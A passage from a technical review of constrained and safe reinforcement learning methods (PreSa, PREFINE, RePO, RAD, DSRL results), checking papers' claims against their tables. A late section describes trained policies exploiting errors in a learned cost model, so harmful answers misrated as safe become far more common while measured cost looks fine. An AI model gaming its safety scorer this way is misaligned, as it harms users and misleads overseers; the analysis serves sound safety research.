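The safe score never exceeds 4. Past 0.5 it falls, but the unsafe score falls faster, which lowers the average, so the label probability continues to rise. With BulletGym's β of 1 and δ of 0.95, the policy meets the constraint at 0.35, well below the steering that the labeller marked as safe. With SafetyGym's β of 0.2 and δ of 0.9, a policy that exactly copies the safe clip fails the constraint, and the car has to steer harder, at about 0.6, to meet it. Steering at 1 would satisfy both versions, although nobody has recorded what happens at that value.

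Real datasets contain many clips from similar states, which restrict the policy more than these two do, and the comparisons also influence the result. But the example shows that δ has no fixed relation to a limit on collisions or speed. The cost limit affects PreSa only through the labels. The updates to λ depend on how well the policy separates the stored segments and don't use the cost of the policy's own actions.

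### The lemmas and the claim about deployment

Gong and colleagues prove two lemmas to support the safety term. The first is that a segment's score equals its log-probability under the policy minus the reference point, up to constants. The proof treats the segment's log-probability under the reference policy as one of those constants. That log-probability stays fixed during training but differs between segments, so we can't tell from the scores which segments are most likely under the policy.

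For example, suppose the reference policy gives the actions in an unsafe segment a log-probability of −10 and those in a safe segment −20. Training leaves the first unchanged and raises the second to −14, so the summed log-ratios are 0 and 6. With β = 1, the reference point is 3, both label probabilities are 0.953, and the policy satisfies the constraint for δ = 0.95. The trained policy is safer than the reference policy, but given the recorded states, it is still e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to take the unsafe sequence of actions as the safe one.

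The second lemma concerns new data. Let F̂ be the mean label probability on N stored segments, and let F be its expected value for fresh segments from the same source. With probability at least 1 − τ, every policy that the network can represent satisfies

$$\bigl|F(\pi)-\hat F(\pi)\bigr|\le 2\,\mathfrak{R}_N+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2N}}$$

For 20,000 segments and 95 per cent confidence, the square root is about 0.01. The other term contains the Rademacher complexity ℜ_N, a measure of how well the network could fit random labels. Gong and colleagues give no value for it. If the network could fit random labels almost perfectly, ℜ_N would be about one half, and the bound would permit a difference of 1, which does not constrain a probability at all. The proof also assumes independent segments, although many may come from the same trajectory, and treats the reference point as fixed, even though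 training computes it from the data.

Even if all these assumptions held, the lemma would cover only segments from the source that produced the dataset. It therefore does not support Gong and colleagues' conclusion that a policy that passes their test will, with high confidence, "remain safe when deployed", because a deployed policy chooses its own actions and so affects which states it reaches. For example, if every recorded car stays near the middle of its lane and the trained policy drifts slightly to the right at each step, after 50 steps it may be at the edge of the road, in a position that no stored segment contains. The policy could classify every stored label correctly without having learned anything about what to do there. Collecting more segments from the same careful drivers would tighten the bound without adding any information about the edge of the road.

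A guarantee can support a claim about deployment only if it bounds both the difference between the states in the dataset and the states the policy visits, and the cost of the policy's actions in those states. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which also learns from stored data, tests safety labels on a random sample of stored trajectories, but calls a policy safe only if the policy's own expected cost is within the limit.

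### PREFINE: stored actions against the policy's own

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) also trains a control policy offline without reward or cost models, but it uses no multiplier. It starts with a policy that already earns high rewards and tries to make it safer. It needs two small sets of trajectories, and the experiments used 100 safe ones with high rewards and 20 unsafe ones.

The natural approach would be to run DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe actions. DPO compares two actions in the same state, however, and two recorded trajectories rarely pass through exactly the same state. PREFINE therefore takes each stored state and samples a second action from the current policy. If the stored action comes from a safe trajectory, the loss treats it as better than the sampled one. If it comes from an unsafe trajectory, the loss treats the sampled action as better. With a⁺ for the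 better action and a⁻ for the worse, each pair contributes

$$-\log\operatorname{logistic}\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right]\right)$$

For pairs from safe trajectories, the loss also includes −κ log π(a⁺ | s), which encourages the policy to imitate the stored action. Verma and colleagues write the weight κ as λ, but it is a constant they set in advance, 1.6 for the SafetyGym tasks and 1 for BulletGym. Without this term, the reward fell sharply within the first 10,000 training steps.

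Nobody checks whether the sampled action is better or worse than the stored one. An unsafe trajectory contains many harmless actions, and the policy's alternative to one of them may be more dangerous. To estimate the noise, Verma and colleagues measured how often the stored and sampled behaviour had different safety labels. The share fell from about 70 to 62 per cent in the running task HalfCheetah and from 54 to 38 per cent in the walking task Walker2d. They interpret this as a decline in misleading comparisons. But the figures don't show how many comparisons are wrong, because they also count pairs of a safe stored action and an unsafe sampled one, which fit the loss's assumption.

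PREFINE met the cost limit in 11 of 12 simulated tasks. The table shows six of them, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1. Higher rewards are better.

| Task | Starting policy: reward | Starting policy: cost | PREFINE: reward | PREFINE: cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AntVelocity | 0.93 | 8.04 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 0.99 | 8.01 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| PointGoal | 0.64 | 2.82 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
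| CarRun | 0.99 | 1.89 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| BallRun | 0.95 | 3.88 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| CarCircle | 0.97 | 4.58 | 0.54 | 1.23 |

Averaged over all 12 tasks, PREFINE reduced the cost from 5.65 to 0.36, but the reward also fell from 0.87 to 0.65. This is a large improvement in safety, but Verma and colleagues overstate the result when they write that PREFINE maintains expert-level performance. In BallRun, for example, it lost more than half the reward while ending far below the cost limit. A baseline that imitated only the safe trajectories exceeded the limit in six tasks. In Walker2d, PREFINE finished in about an hour and a half, while two methods that estimate costs or match distributions took more than ten hours.

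The experiments used the simulator's true costs and rewards to choose the safe and unsafe trajectories, so they don't test human judgement. In CarRun, the safe and unsafe sets have the same reported mean cost, 34.84, which is either a misprint or a sign that the labels there carried little information about cost. The results also aren't directly comparable with PreSa's, because PREFINE started from a policy trained on high-reward trajectories and used different cost limits.

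PREFINE uses its cost limit only to sort the training trajectories into sets. To correct the final cost in CarCircle, which was 23 per cent too high, a developer would have to change β, κ or the data and train again. PreSa's multiplier makes part of this adjustment automatically, but only in response to misclassified labels.

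## Results on simulated robots and driving

PreSa's constraint applies to stored labels, so one has to run the trained policy to check whether its true cost is within the limit. Gong and colleagues did this on DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a widely used benchmark for learning safe behaviour from fixed datasets.

### The benchmark

DSRL comes from Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It contains more than 75,000 recorded trajectories from 38 tasks in three suites. A paper from November 2026, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, still uses it and describes what earns reward and cost in each suite:

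| Suite | Tasks | What earns reward | What incurs cost |
|---|---:|---|---|
| SafetyGym | 21 | Completing a navigation task or running forward | Entering a hazard or exceeding a speed limit |
| BulletGym | 8 | Running forward or moving along a circle | Leaving a safe region or exceeding a speed limit |
| MetaDrive | 9 | Driving to a destination | Hitting other vehicles or leaving the road |

To create the data, Liu and colleagues trained agents on the true rewards and costs under many different cost limits, then removed near-duplicate trajectories. The datasets therefore include both reckless runs and skilled, safe ones, which may be much rarer in a real company's logs.

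The benchmark rescales both scores. If R is a policy's average total reward, C its average total cost and b the limit, then

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}},\qquad C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C}{b}$$

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest total rewards observed for the task. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1. The standard test trains each method for three limits with three random seeds each, runs every policy for 20 episodes and averages the results.

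This average can hide a violation. In DroneCircle, PreSa's normalised cost was 1.34 at a limit of 10, 0.55 at a limit of 20 and 0.29 at a limit of 40. The average is 0.72, so the task counts as safe even though the policies broke the strictest limit.

The benchmark is hard even for methods that are given the true costs. BCQ-Lag combines offline reinforcement learning with a Lagrange multiplier and the proportional and derivative terms described earlier. In the main results from Liu and colleagues, its cost averaged 2.88 on SafetyGym and 3.70 on BulletGym. They attribute the difficulty to inaccurate estimates of future cost, which make some policies unsafe and others too conservative.

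### PreSa and six other methods

Gong and colleagues trained PreSa on the 10,000 program-labelled pairs per task described earlier, and compared it with three methods that learn from similar feedback:

- Safe-RLHF (CDT) fits a reward model and a cost model, then uses their scores to train a Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a sequence model that predicts actions for a given reward and cost target.
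- BC-Safe-Seg imitates only the segments labelled safe.
- Binary Alignment calls a segment good if it is both safe and preferred, calls all others bad, and trains on PreSa's safety term alone.

Three more baselines use the benchmark's true values. CDT trains on the true rewards and costs, BC-Safe imitates only the trajectories within the cost limit, and BC-All imitates all trajectories. The table gives the averages from the paper's appendix as reward / cost. The last column gives the number of tasks with an average cost of at most 1.

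| Method | SafetyGym | BulletGym | MetaDrive | Safe tasks (of 38) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PreSa | 0.25 / 1.23 | 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.51 | 31 |
| Safe-RLHF (CDT) | 0.32 / 1.70 | 0.59 / 1.49 | 0.37 / 1.25 | 12 |
| BC-Safe-Seg | 0.38 / 1.34 | 0.53 / 2.11 | 0.10 / 0.17 | 21 |
| Binary Alignment | 0.03 / 1.22 | 0.23 / 1.27 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 28 |
| CDT, true values | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |
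| BC-Safe, true costs | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 |
| BC-All | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 7 |

The paper's main table covers only 17 of the 38 tasks and makes PreSa look safer than the full results do. For the ten SafetyGym tasks shown, it gives an average cost of 0.78, but the listed costs average 0.89. Over all 21 SafetyGym tasks the average is 1.23, which is above the limit. The main table omits PreSa's three worst SafetyGym results: Hopper at 5.89, HalfCheetah at 4.11 and CarCircle1 at 2.86. For BulletGym the average rises from 0.29 on the four tasks shown to 0.81 on all eight, mostly because of AntCircle, where the cost was 3.78.

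The claim that PreSa is safer than the adapted Safe RLHF holds up well. PreSa has a lower average cost in all three suites and keeps cost within the limit on 19 more tasks, though it also earns less reward in every suite. Binary Alignment has nearly as many safe tasks as PreSa, but mostly because it achieves very little, with an average reward of zero on MetaDrive.

The results also support the argument that errors in learned rewards and costs do more damage in long control tasks. CDT stays within the limit on 21 tasks when trained on true rewards and costs, but on only 12 when trained on learned ones. Even with the true ones, it is safe on ten fewer tasks than PreSa, so some of PreSa's lead over Safe-RLHF (CDT) may come from the choice of CDT.

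The abstract's claim that PreSa outperforms methods with true rewards and costs is too broad. PreSa is safe on more tasks than CDT and BC-All, but on exactly as many as BC-Safe. BC-Safe earns more reward than PreSa on both SafetyGym, where its cost is much lower, and BulletGym, where the costs are nearly the same. PreSa does better on both measures only on MetaDrive. The tables don't show how much results varied between seeds, so a difference as small as 0.81 against 0.82 is weak evidence that one method is better.

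Gong and colleagues point out that PreSa works with much less information than the methods that use true values. This is a fair point about CDT, which reads a reward and a cost at every step, but not about BC-Safe, which ignores rewards and needs only one yes-or-no judgement per trajectory. For DSRL, that means about 2,000 judgements per task on average, while PreSa's data contain 20,000 safety labels and 10,000 comparisons. Judging a whole trajectory takes longer, and a person might struggle to say whether a robot had spent more than 20 steps in hazards. Still, anyone able to collect PreSa's feedback should probably first try labelling whole trajectories and cloning the safe ones.

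PreSa often stays well below the cost limit. In BallCircle it used 3 per cent of the allowed cost and earned a reward of 0.22, while BC-Safe used 65 per cent and earned 0.52. An ordinary Lagrangian method would lower λ here, but PreSa's updates don't use the policy's true cost.

### How much the settings matter

Gong and colleagues write that PreSa "remains robust across different choices" of α, which scales the comparison loss, and β, which scales the safety scores. Results on the two tasks in the main text already cast doubt on this. In BallRun, the cost rises from 0.09 to 2.80 when α goes from 0.2 to 0.6, and to 2.67 when β goes from 1 to 0.75. DroneCircle also exceeds the limit at both settings. These could look like isolated failures, since BallRun is safe again at α = 0.8 and β = 0.5.

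The appendix shows a wider problem. With the default settings, the average cost on BulletGym is 0.81. The researchers tried 13 alternatives, changing one setting at a time, and the average was above 1 for all of them:

| Setting | Default | Average BulletGym cost at other values |
|---|---:|---|
| α | 0.2 | 1.26 at 0.4; 2.12 at 0.6; 1.35 at 0.8 |
| β | 1 | 1.19 at 0.25; 1.23 at 0.5; 1.88 at 0.75 |
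| η | 0.1 | 1.65 at 0.5; 2.42 at 1; 2.83 at 5 |
| δ | 0.95 | 2.54 at 0.55; 2.00 at 0.65; 1.88 at 0.75; 1.68 at 0.85 |

AntCircle inflates these averages because its cost is far over the limit at nearly every setting, but the number of safe tasks follows a similar pattern. Seven of the eight are safe at the default settings, four or five at most of the other values of α and β, and only CarRun at α = 0.6 or β = 0.75. A user can find the good settings by measuring the true cost in a simulator, but one with only a fixed dataset can't do this and would have little reason to prefer an α of 0.2 to one of 0.4.

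Raising the required label probability, δ, from 0.55 to 0.95 lowered the cost in BallRun from 1.94 to 0.09, as expected, and lowered the reward from 0.35 to 0.19. But as the steering example suggested, a given δ doesn't correspond to a particular cost. With δ at 0.95, the cost was 9 per cent of the limit in BallRun and almost four times the limit in AntCircle.

The weights on safe and unsafe segments have the largest effect. On four BulletGym tasks, removing them raised the average cost from 0.29 to 3.72 and cut the reward from 0.28 to 0.02. The weights seem to help by making unsafe behaviour count far more in training, and much less by correcting the imbalance between safe and unsafe labels, which is the explanation Gong and colleagues give. At η = 1 the two classes have equal influence, but the average cost on the same four tasks is still 3.02. All four tasks become safe only at η = 0.1,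 where unsafe segments count ten times as much as safe ones.

### How much feedback, and how clean

PreSa doesn't need all 10,000 pairs. On BulletGym the average cost was 2.01 with 100 pairs, 1.09 with 500 and 0.84 with 2,000, while the reward hardly changed. With 5,000 pairs the cost was 0.96, slightly worse than with 2,000, which suggests how noisy these averages are. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues measured for short clips, 2,000 comparisons would take one person two to three hours, plus time for the 4,000 safety labels.

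Mistakes in the safety labels matter more for safety than mistakes in the comparisons. Gong and colleagues flipped a random share of the labels in four tasks:

| Task | No labels flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BallRun | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 1.49 |
| BallCircle | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| DroneRun | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| DroneCircle | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 1.41 |

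All four tasks stayed within the cost limit when one label in ten was wrong, a realistic error rate. Real mistakes may do more harm than random ones, because a labeller who thinks fast driving is fine will mislabel the same kind of segment every time. Every cost also stayed within the limit when comparisons were flipped instead of labels, but flipping 30 per cent of them reduced the reward in DroneCircle from 0.54 to 0.18.

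The researchers conclude that PreSa consistently beats the baselines when safety labels are noisy, but Binary Alignment is an exception. In BallRun with 30 per cent of labels flipped, its cost was 0.13 against PreSa's 1.49. In DroneRun both methods were safe at every noise level, and Binary Alignment earned more reward whenever there was noise. Binary Alignment's cost in BallRun fell from 4.79 with no noise to 0.04 with 10 per cent of labels flipped. Noise shouldn't make a method safer, so the 4.79 may reflect an unstable training run.

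When Gong and colleagues removed every pair whose preferred segment was unsafe, including pairs in which both segments were unsafe, the average BulletGym cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77 and the reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05. They conclude that even unsafe segments carry useful information about reward.

That is plausible, but if the safety labels were removed with the pairs, the classifier also lost most of its examples of unsafe behaviour. At the strictest limit in BallRun, four segments in five are unsafe, and after filtering, an unsafe segment can remain only as the less preferred segment in a pair. The smaller dataset alone is an unlikely cause, since 2,000 unfiltered pairs worked almost as well as 10,000. Removing only the comparisons and keeping all the labels would distinguish between the two explanations.

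### A driving study with human labels

In all the tests described so far, a program gave the feedback. Gong and colleagues also ran a study with human labellers, in which the tasks were crossing an intersection and making a U-turn in a highway simulator. The researchers trained policies with different cost functions and sampled pairs of segments from them. Labellers judged which segment completed the task better, whether each was safe, and which was better overall. They made each kind of judgement in a separate run, with the clips in a new order, so that one answer would not influence the next.

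PreSa, contrastive preference learning and Safe-RLHF (CDT) each learned from this feedback. PreSa used the task comparisons and the safety labels, and contrastive preference learning used only the overall preferences. People then judged the resulting drives without knowing which method had produced them. The completion scores are relative to PreSa.

| Method | Safe at intersection | Safe at U-turn | Average safe | Average task completion |
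|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PreSa | 87% | 83% | 85% | 1.00 |
| Contrastive, overall preferences | 80% | 73% | 77% | 0.91 |
| Safe-RLHF (CDT) | 70% | 55% | 63% | 0.87 |

The study is small. The paper describes the evaluation as 10 trajectories per method across three seeds. All but one of the safety percentages match a whole number of safe trajectories out of 30, which suggests 10 trajectories per seed in each task. If so, PreSa produced 51 safe drives out of 60 and the contrastive method 46. That gap of five could easily be chance. The gap of 13 or 14 between PreSa and Safe-RLHF (CDT) is more convincing, although drives from the same trained policy are not independent.

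Gong and colleagues take the comparison with overall preferences as evidence for collecting usefulness and safety judgements separately. This is consistent with the language-model results from Dai and colleagues. But PreSa also received three judgements per pair instead of one and used a different training objective, so the study can't isolate the benefit of separate questions. The study also set no safety limit, so 85 per cent is only a relative success, and about one PreSa drive in seven was still unsafe.

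### Other offline methods from 2026

Several other methods published in 2026 learn from fixed datasets without a numerical cost for each step. Their results can't be ranked because the methods use different limits, tasks and data, but they show which kinds of safety information are enough.

*Certified Safety Curation* uses comparisons to choose training data instead of training a policy on them directly. A program standing in for a labeller picks the safer of two clips, and a Bradley-Terry model learns a score for each state from these choices. The method averages the scores over each trajectory, sets a cut-off using 200 yes-or-no trajectory labels, and trains a policy to imitate the trajectories above it. The resulting policies met the limit in 12 of 15 SafetyGym tasks, the same number as BC-Safe with a label on every trajectory. Contrastive preference learning on the same comparisons met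 the limit in four tasks, and imitating safe segments met it in two.

These results support judging safety over whole trajectories. Avoiding an obstacle takes many steps, and a method that keeps or drops short pieces can lose part of the manoeuvre. The paper did not test PreSa, but the curated policies did well in Hopper and HalfCheetah, two of PreSa's worst tasks, with an average cost of about 3 in each against a limit of 20. They failed in PointButton2 and PointCircle2, where PreSa's average cost was within the limit, although that average also includes results under more lenient limits. The comparisons added little, since a classifier trained on 200 trajectory labels alone produced safe policies in 11 tasks.

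*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) starts from a few trajectories marked as bad examples, such as recordings of drivers running red lights, and a large set of high-reward trajectories of mixed safety. A cost model learns to score the bad examples higher than the rest. The policy then imitates the large dataset while paying a penalty for predicted cost. The penalty's weight rises when the policy's actions have a higher predicted cost than the recorded ones, so nobody sets an explicit limit. In six DSRL tasks with five seeds each, OSIL was nearly 2.8 times as safe as the best baseline. In PointCircle2, its safety declined gradually as the number of bad examples fell from 50 to 5. OSIL also depends on the large dataset consisting mostly of high-reward behaviour.

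Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, removed every violation from the data for 17 SafetyGym tasks and trained policies to imitate the rest. These policies exceeded the cost limit in all 17 tasks, with an average cost of 4.44 on a scale where the limit is 1, equal to ten units of cost. Some recorded states are safe but lead to an unavoidable accident, as when a robot is already moving too fast to stop before a wall, and data without accidents don't show that such states are dangerous.

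PROCO uses a language model to turn a written description of the danger into a cost function, and checks the function against 100 unsafe examples. A learned model of the environment then simulates how recorded situations might go wrong. Adding PROCO to an existing algorithm, FISOR, raised the number of safe tasks from 0 to 15 and lowered the average cost from 10.70 to 0.60, but it also cut the average reward from 0.50 to 0.14. Unlike PreSa, PROCO needs numerical rewards.

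*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) replaces both rewards and costs with two sets of demonstrations, one safe but possibly slow and the other high-performing but possibly unsafe. A larger unlabelled dataset shows how actions change the situation. The method trains the policy to imitate the high performers as closely as possible while taking only actions that a safe demonstrator might take. A classifier estimates which actions those are, and a multiplier λ increases their weight in training by a factor of e^λ.

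Meeting this constraint exactly may require an infinite λ, as with the strictest limit in the two-response example. On a rearranged version of DSRL, Seo and colleagues report that their method trades off safety and performance better than the baselines. It also substantially outperformed the baselines on a real mobile robot, which learned to navigate from recordings of people steering it.

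## Judging whether the safety limit is met

A trained policy can appear to meet its limit and still do serious harm. The limit may allow the harm, the cost model may score it too low, or the policy may behave worse in use than it did on the data. These problems need separate checks because fixing one doesn't fix the others. For example, even a perfect cost model doesn't prevent harm that the limit allows.

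### What an average allows

Suppose 95 per cent of a language model's responses have a cost of −2 and 5 per cent have a cost of 20. The average is 0.95 × (−2) + 0.05 × 20 = −0.9, so the model meets a limit of 0 although one response in 20 is severely harmful. Lowering the limit may not help. If the cost of the safe responses falls from −2 to −5, the average falls to −3.75, which meets even the limit of −3 from the later rounds of Safe RLHF, but the harmful responses are as common as before.

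Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". To show it in training, they chose prompts for which the average cost of Alpaca-7B's answers was already near or below the limit, although many were unsafe. Training with an ordinary limit on the average cost left about a third of the answers in each batch unsafe. The C-DPO model described earlier probably had the same problem, since its average cost was just below zero and its costs varied very widely.

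### Penalising each unsafe response

Their method, RePO, replaces each negative cost with zero before taking the average:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\bigl(0,\,C(x,y)\bigr)\bigr]$$

J_R includes the KL penalty. In the example, the new average is 0.05 × 20 = 1, however safe the other 95 per cent of responses are. This average falls only if the harmful responses become rarer or milder.

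The fixed penalty in CS-RLHF also contains a maximum, but it is applied after averaging. The model in the example would receive no penalty, since max(0, −0.9) = 0. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their limit holds only on average. They argue that a limit on every response would make training brittle, because the single worst violation would drive training. RePO avoids this problem by averaging the violations.

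RePO splits each batch of answers in two. It maximises reward alone for answers with a cost of 0 or less, and uses the weighting from Safe RLHF for the rest. Training never pushes a safe answer to become safer, which should reduce needless caution. But because the treatment of each answer depends on which side of zero its cost falls, an error in the cost model's zero point causes more harm than it would under a limit on the average cost.

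The multiplier works differently too. The average of max(0, C) can't be negative, so λ can only rise or stay level:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\min\bigl(\lambda+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0,C)],\;\lambda_{\max}\bigr)$$

When a quantity is never negative and its limit is zero, no policy can be strictly below the limit, so Slater's condition fails and the usual duality argument doesn't apply. Peng and colleagues prove that their min-max problem is nevertheless equivalent to forbidding every response with a positive cost. With a KL penalty, though, no finite λ reduces a response's probability to zero, so real training only approaches the strict limit. In the experiments, λ was capped at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama-3.2-3B.

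The cost model and GPT-4o judged the results on largely different prompts:

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o | Change in reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
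| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% | +2.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

Comparing average cost alone can hide most of the difference in how often two models give unsafe answers. On Alpaca-7B, RePO's average cost is only 1.35 points lower than Safe RLHF's, but 3.9 per cent of its answers are unsafe, compared with 9.4 per cent of Safe RLHF's.

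Peng and colleagues go too far in treating the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the maximum alone. On Alpaca-7B, they compared their model with the public Beaver-v1, which other researchers had trained with different settings. On Llama-3.2-3B, they trained both models themselves, but with different learning rates, and they scaled down the reward for RePO. The evidence on usefulness is also limited. The learned reward rose slightly for both models, but GPT-4o compared pairs of answers under instructions to put harmlessness first.

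### Limits on the whole cost distribution

Another approach is to limit the tail of the cost distribution directly. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of responses does not exceed. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst share ε:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\epsilon=\frac{1}{\epsilon}\int_{1-\epsilon}^{1}Q(q)\,dq$$

In the example, the worst 10 per cent of responses are the 5 per cent with a cost of 20 and another 5 per cent with a cost of −2. Their average cost is 9, so the model fails a CVaR limit of 0. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) sets this kind of limit on the total cost of a trajectory in control tasks. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related objective for language models, which is to maximise the average reward over the worst share of responses to each prompt. Taking the worst share separately for each prompt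 stops easy prompts from making up for bad answers to hard ones.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the policy's entire cost distribution with that of the reference policy. Their method, RAD, starts from first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that the new policy's cost is no higher than the reference policy's at any quantile. Two policies often fail to dominate each other in either direction, so RAD measures how much lower the new costs are, counting only the quantiles where they are lower:

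$$G_w(\pi)=\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\bigl(0,\;Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\bigr)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

The weights w(q) set how much each quantile of the distribution counts. They can be equal, or they can all fall on the top 10 per cent, which gives a CVaR version. A multiplier λ rises when the gain G_w is below the required amount κ. The program estimates the quantiles from sampled answers and computes a gradient using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible.

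The constraint ignores the quantiles where the new policy has a higher cost than the reference policy. Let H_w be the weighted total of the cost increases at those quantiles. The true reduction in risk is G_w − H_w. Suppose every response from the reference policy has a cost of 0, and the new policy is the one in the example. With equal weights, the gain is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 and the increase is 0.05 × 20 = 1. The policy passes a requirement of κ = 1.5, although the average cost has fallen by only 0.9 and one response in 20 has become severely harmful. The CVaR version also ignores increases. Its gain is 1 and its increase is 10, so the policy passes with κ = 1 even though its CVaR rises from 0 to 9.

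With equal weights, RAD's constraint is weaker than the average limit it replaces, because any policy that lowers the average by κ must have a gain of at least κ. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee requires the increases to vanish. They report that the increases typically approach zero near the end of training, but this is an observation about training runs, so a developer would also have to measure H_w.

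They trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings, using three random seeds for each. The table shows five of the weightings. The "power" and "exponential" weightings rise smoothly towards the worst costs. The last two columns come from HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Weighting | Safe, by cost model | Reward compared with Safe RLHF | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
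|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Equal | 92% | Similar | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| 90th percentile only | 88% | Lower | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst 10 per cent (CVaR) | 97% | Lower | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Power | 96% | Similar | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | Similar | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Safe RLHF gave safe answers 93 per cent of the time according to the same cost model, so the equal weighting and the 90th-percentile weighting did not improve on that rate. The CVaR version had the highest safety rate and much lower costs in the tail, but it was less helpful than Safe RLHF and had a higher average cost. The smooth weightings look like the best compromise because they had a clear lead on HarmBench and kept roughly the same reward, whereas the CVaR version's lead of under four points is smaller than the variation between seeds. RAD also used a simpler training algorithm than Safe RLHF, so the constraint may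 not account for all the difference.

### When the policy exploits the cost model

Stricter limits still depend on the learned cost, and training reinforces harmful answers that the cost model wrongly rates as safe. Even a small error rate can hide a violation of the limit. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers to a prompt are safe, with a reward of 0 and a cost of −2, and the other half are harmful, with a reward of 2 and a true cost of 6. The cost model wrongly assigns a cost of −2 to one in a hundred of the harmful answers, so it is right about 99.5 per cent of all answers. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the closed-form policy almost never gives the harmful answers that the cost model rates correctly. But it multiplies the odds of a misrated one, relative to a safe answer, by e⁴, or about 55, which raises the share of misrated answers from 0.5 per cent to 35 per cent. The true average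 cost is then about 0.8, which exceeds a limit of 0, but the measured average is −2, so an automatic update would lower λ.

Scoring the finished policy with the same cost model repeats the error, because the model would rate every answer in this example as safe. Testing on new prompts would not help, since the error is in the scoring.

The RePO results show how much a safety rating can depend on the judge. The cost model rated 96 per cent of RePO's answers to its test prompts as safe, while GPT-4o rated 72 per cent as safe on a mostly different set of prompts. Peng and colleagues did not use the cost model on most of GPT-4o's prompts because they doubted its accuracy on unfamiliar data. Since both the judge and the prompts changed, the 24-point gap doesn't measure only how far RePO exploited the cost model's mistakes. But the ranking of the methods changed too. On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF was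 ten points safer than SACPO according to the cost model and eight points less safe according to GPT-4o. One would expect this reversal if training had partly fitted the cost model's mistakes, because Safe RLHF had trained against that model and SACPO had not.

One way to limit exploitation of the learned reward is to stop optimising it in time. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* includes a baseline called constrained PPO, which first trains policies to maximise the learned reward and plots their learned scores against scores from a separate gold model. The plot shows the learned score beyond which further training no longer helps, and a second run uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the policy at that score. The method needs a trustworthy gold model from the start.

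A second judge may also disagree because it uses a different definition of harm. Pandit and colleagues label an answer unsafe if it contains anything that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's apparent purpose, so a chemistry explanation for a student could count as unsafe. Other disagreements are errors. The Safe RLHF cost model gave an unsafe score of 0.70 to an answer that refused to help with getting into government databases and called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". The only way to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart is to read a sample of them.

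### A bound for learning from stored comparisons

Even a well-designed cost model has errors because it learns from a limited number of comparisons. Latham and Moharrami work out how far those errors can cause a policy to violate its limit. They require a score, such as a safety score or the welfare of a group of people, to be at least J_min on average. They learn this score from stored comparisons, then search for λ using the closed-form policy.

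The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- People's comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, and each score is a linear function of known features of the prompt and response. The features may come from a fixed neural network, but the theory does not cover a reward model that learns its own features.
- The reference policy gives every response some probability, and the comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space. If some direction hardly varies, the bound becomes very loose.
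- The program can compute averages over prompts and responses exactly. This is realistic for a short list of candidate answers but not for free text.
- Some policy exceeds the minimum score with room to spare.

The minimum also has to be on the same scale as the true score, which comparisons alone cannot fix.

With a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, every learned constraint score is then within ε of the true one. The search starts at λ = 0 and raises λ by the remaining shortfall divided by L, an upper bound on the curvature of the dual function. If R is an upper bound on the best λ for the learned scores, the policy after T updates satisfies

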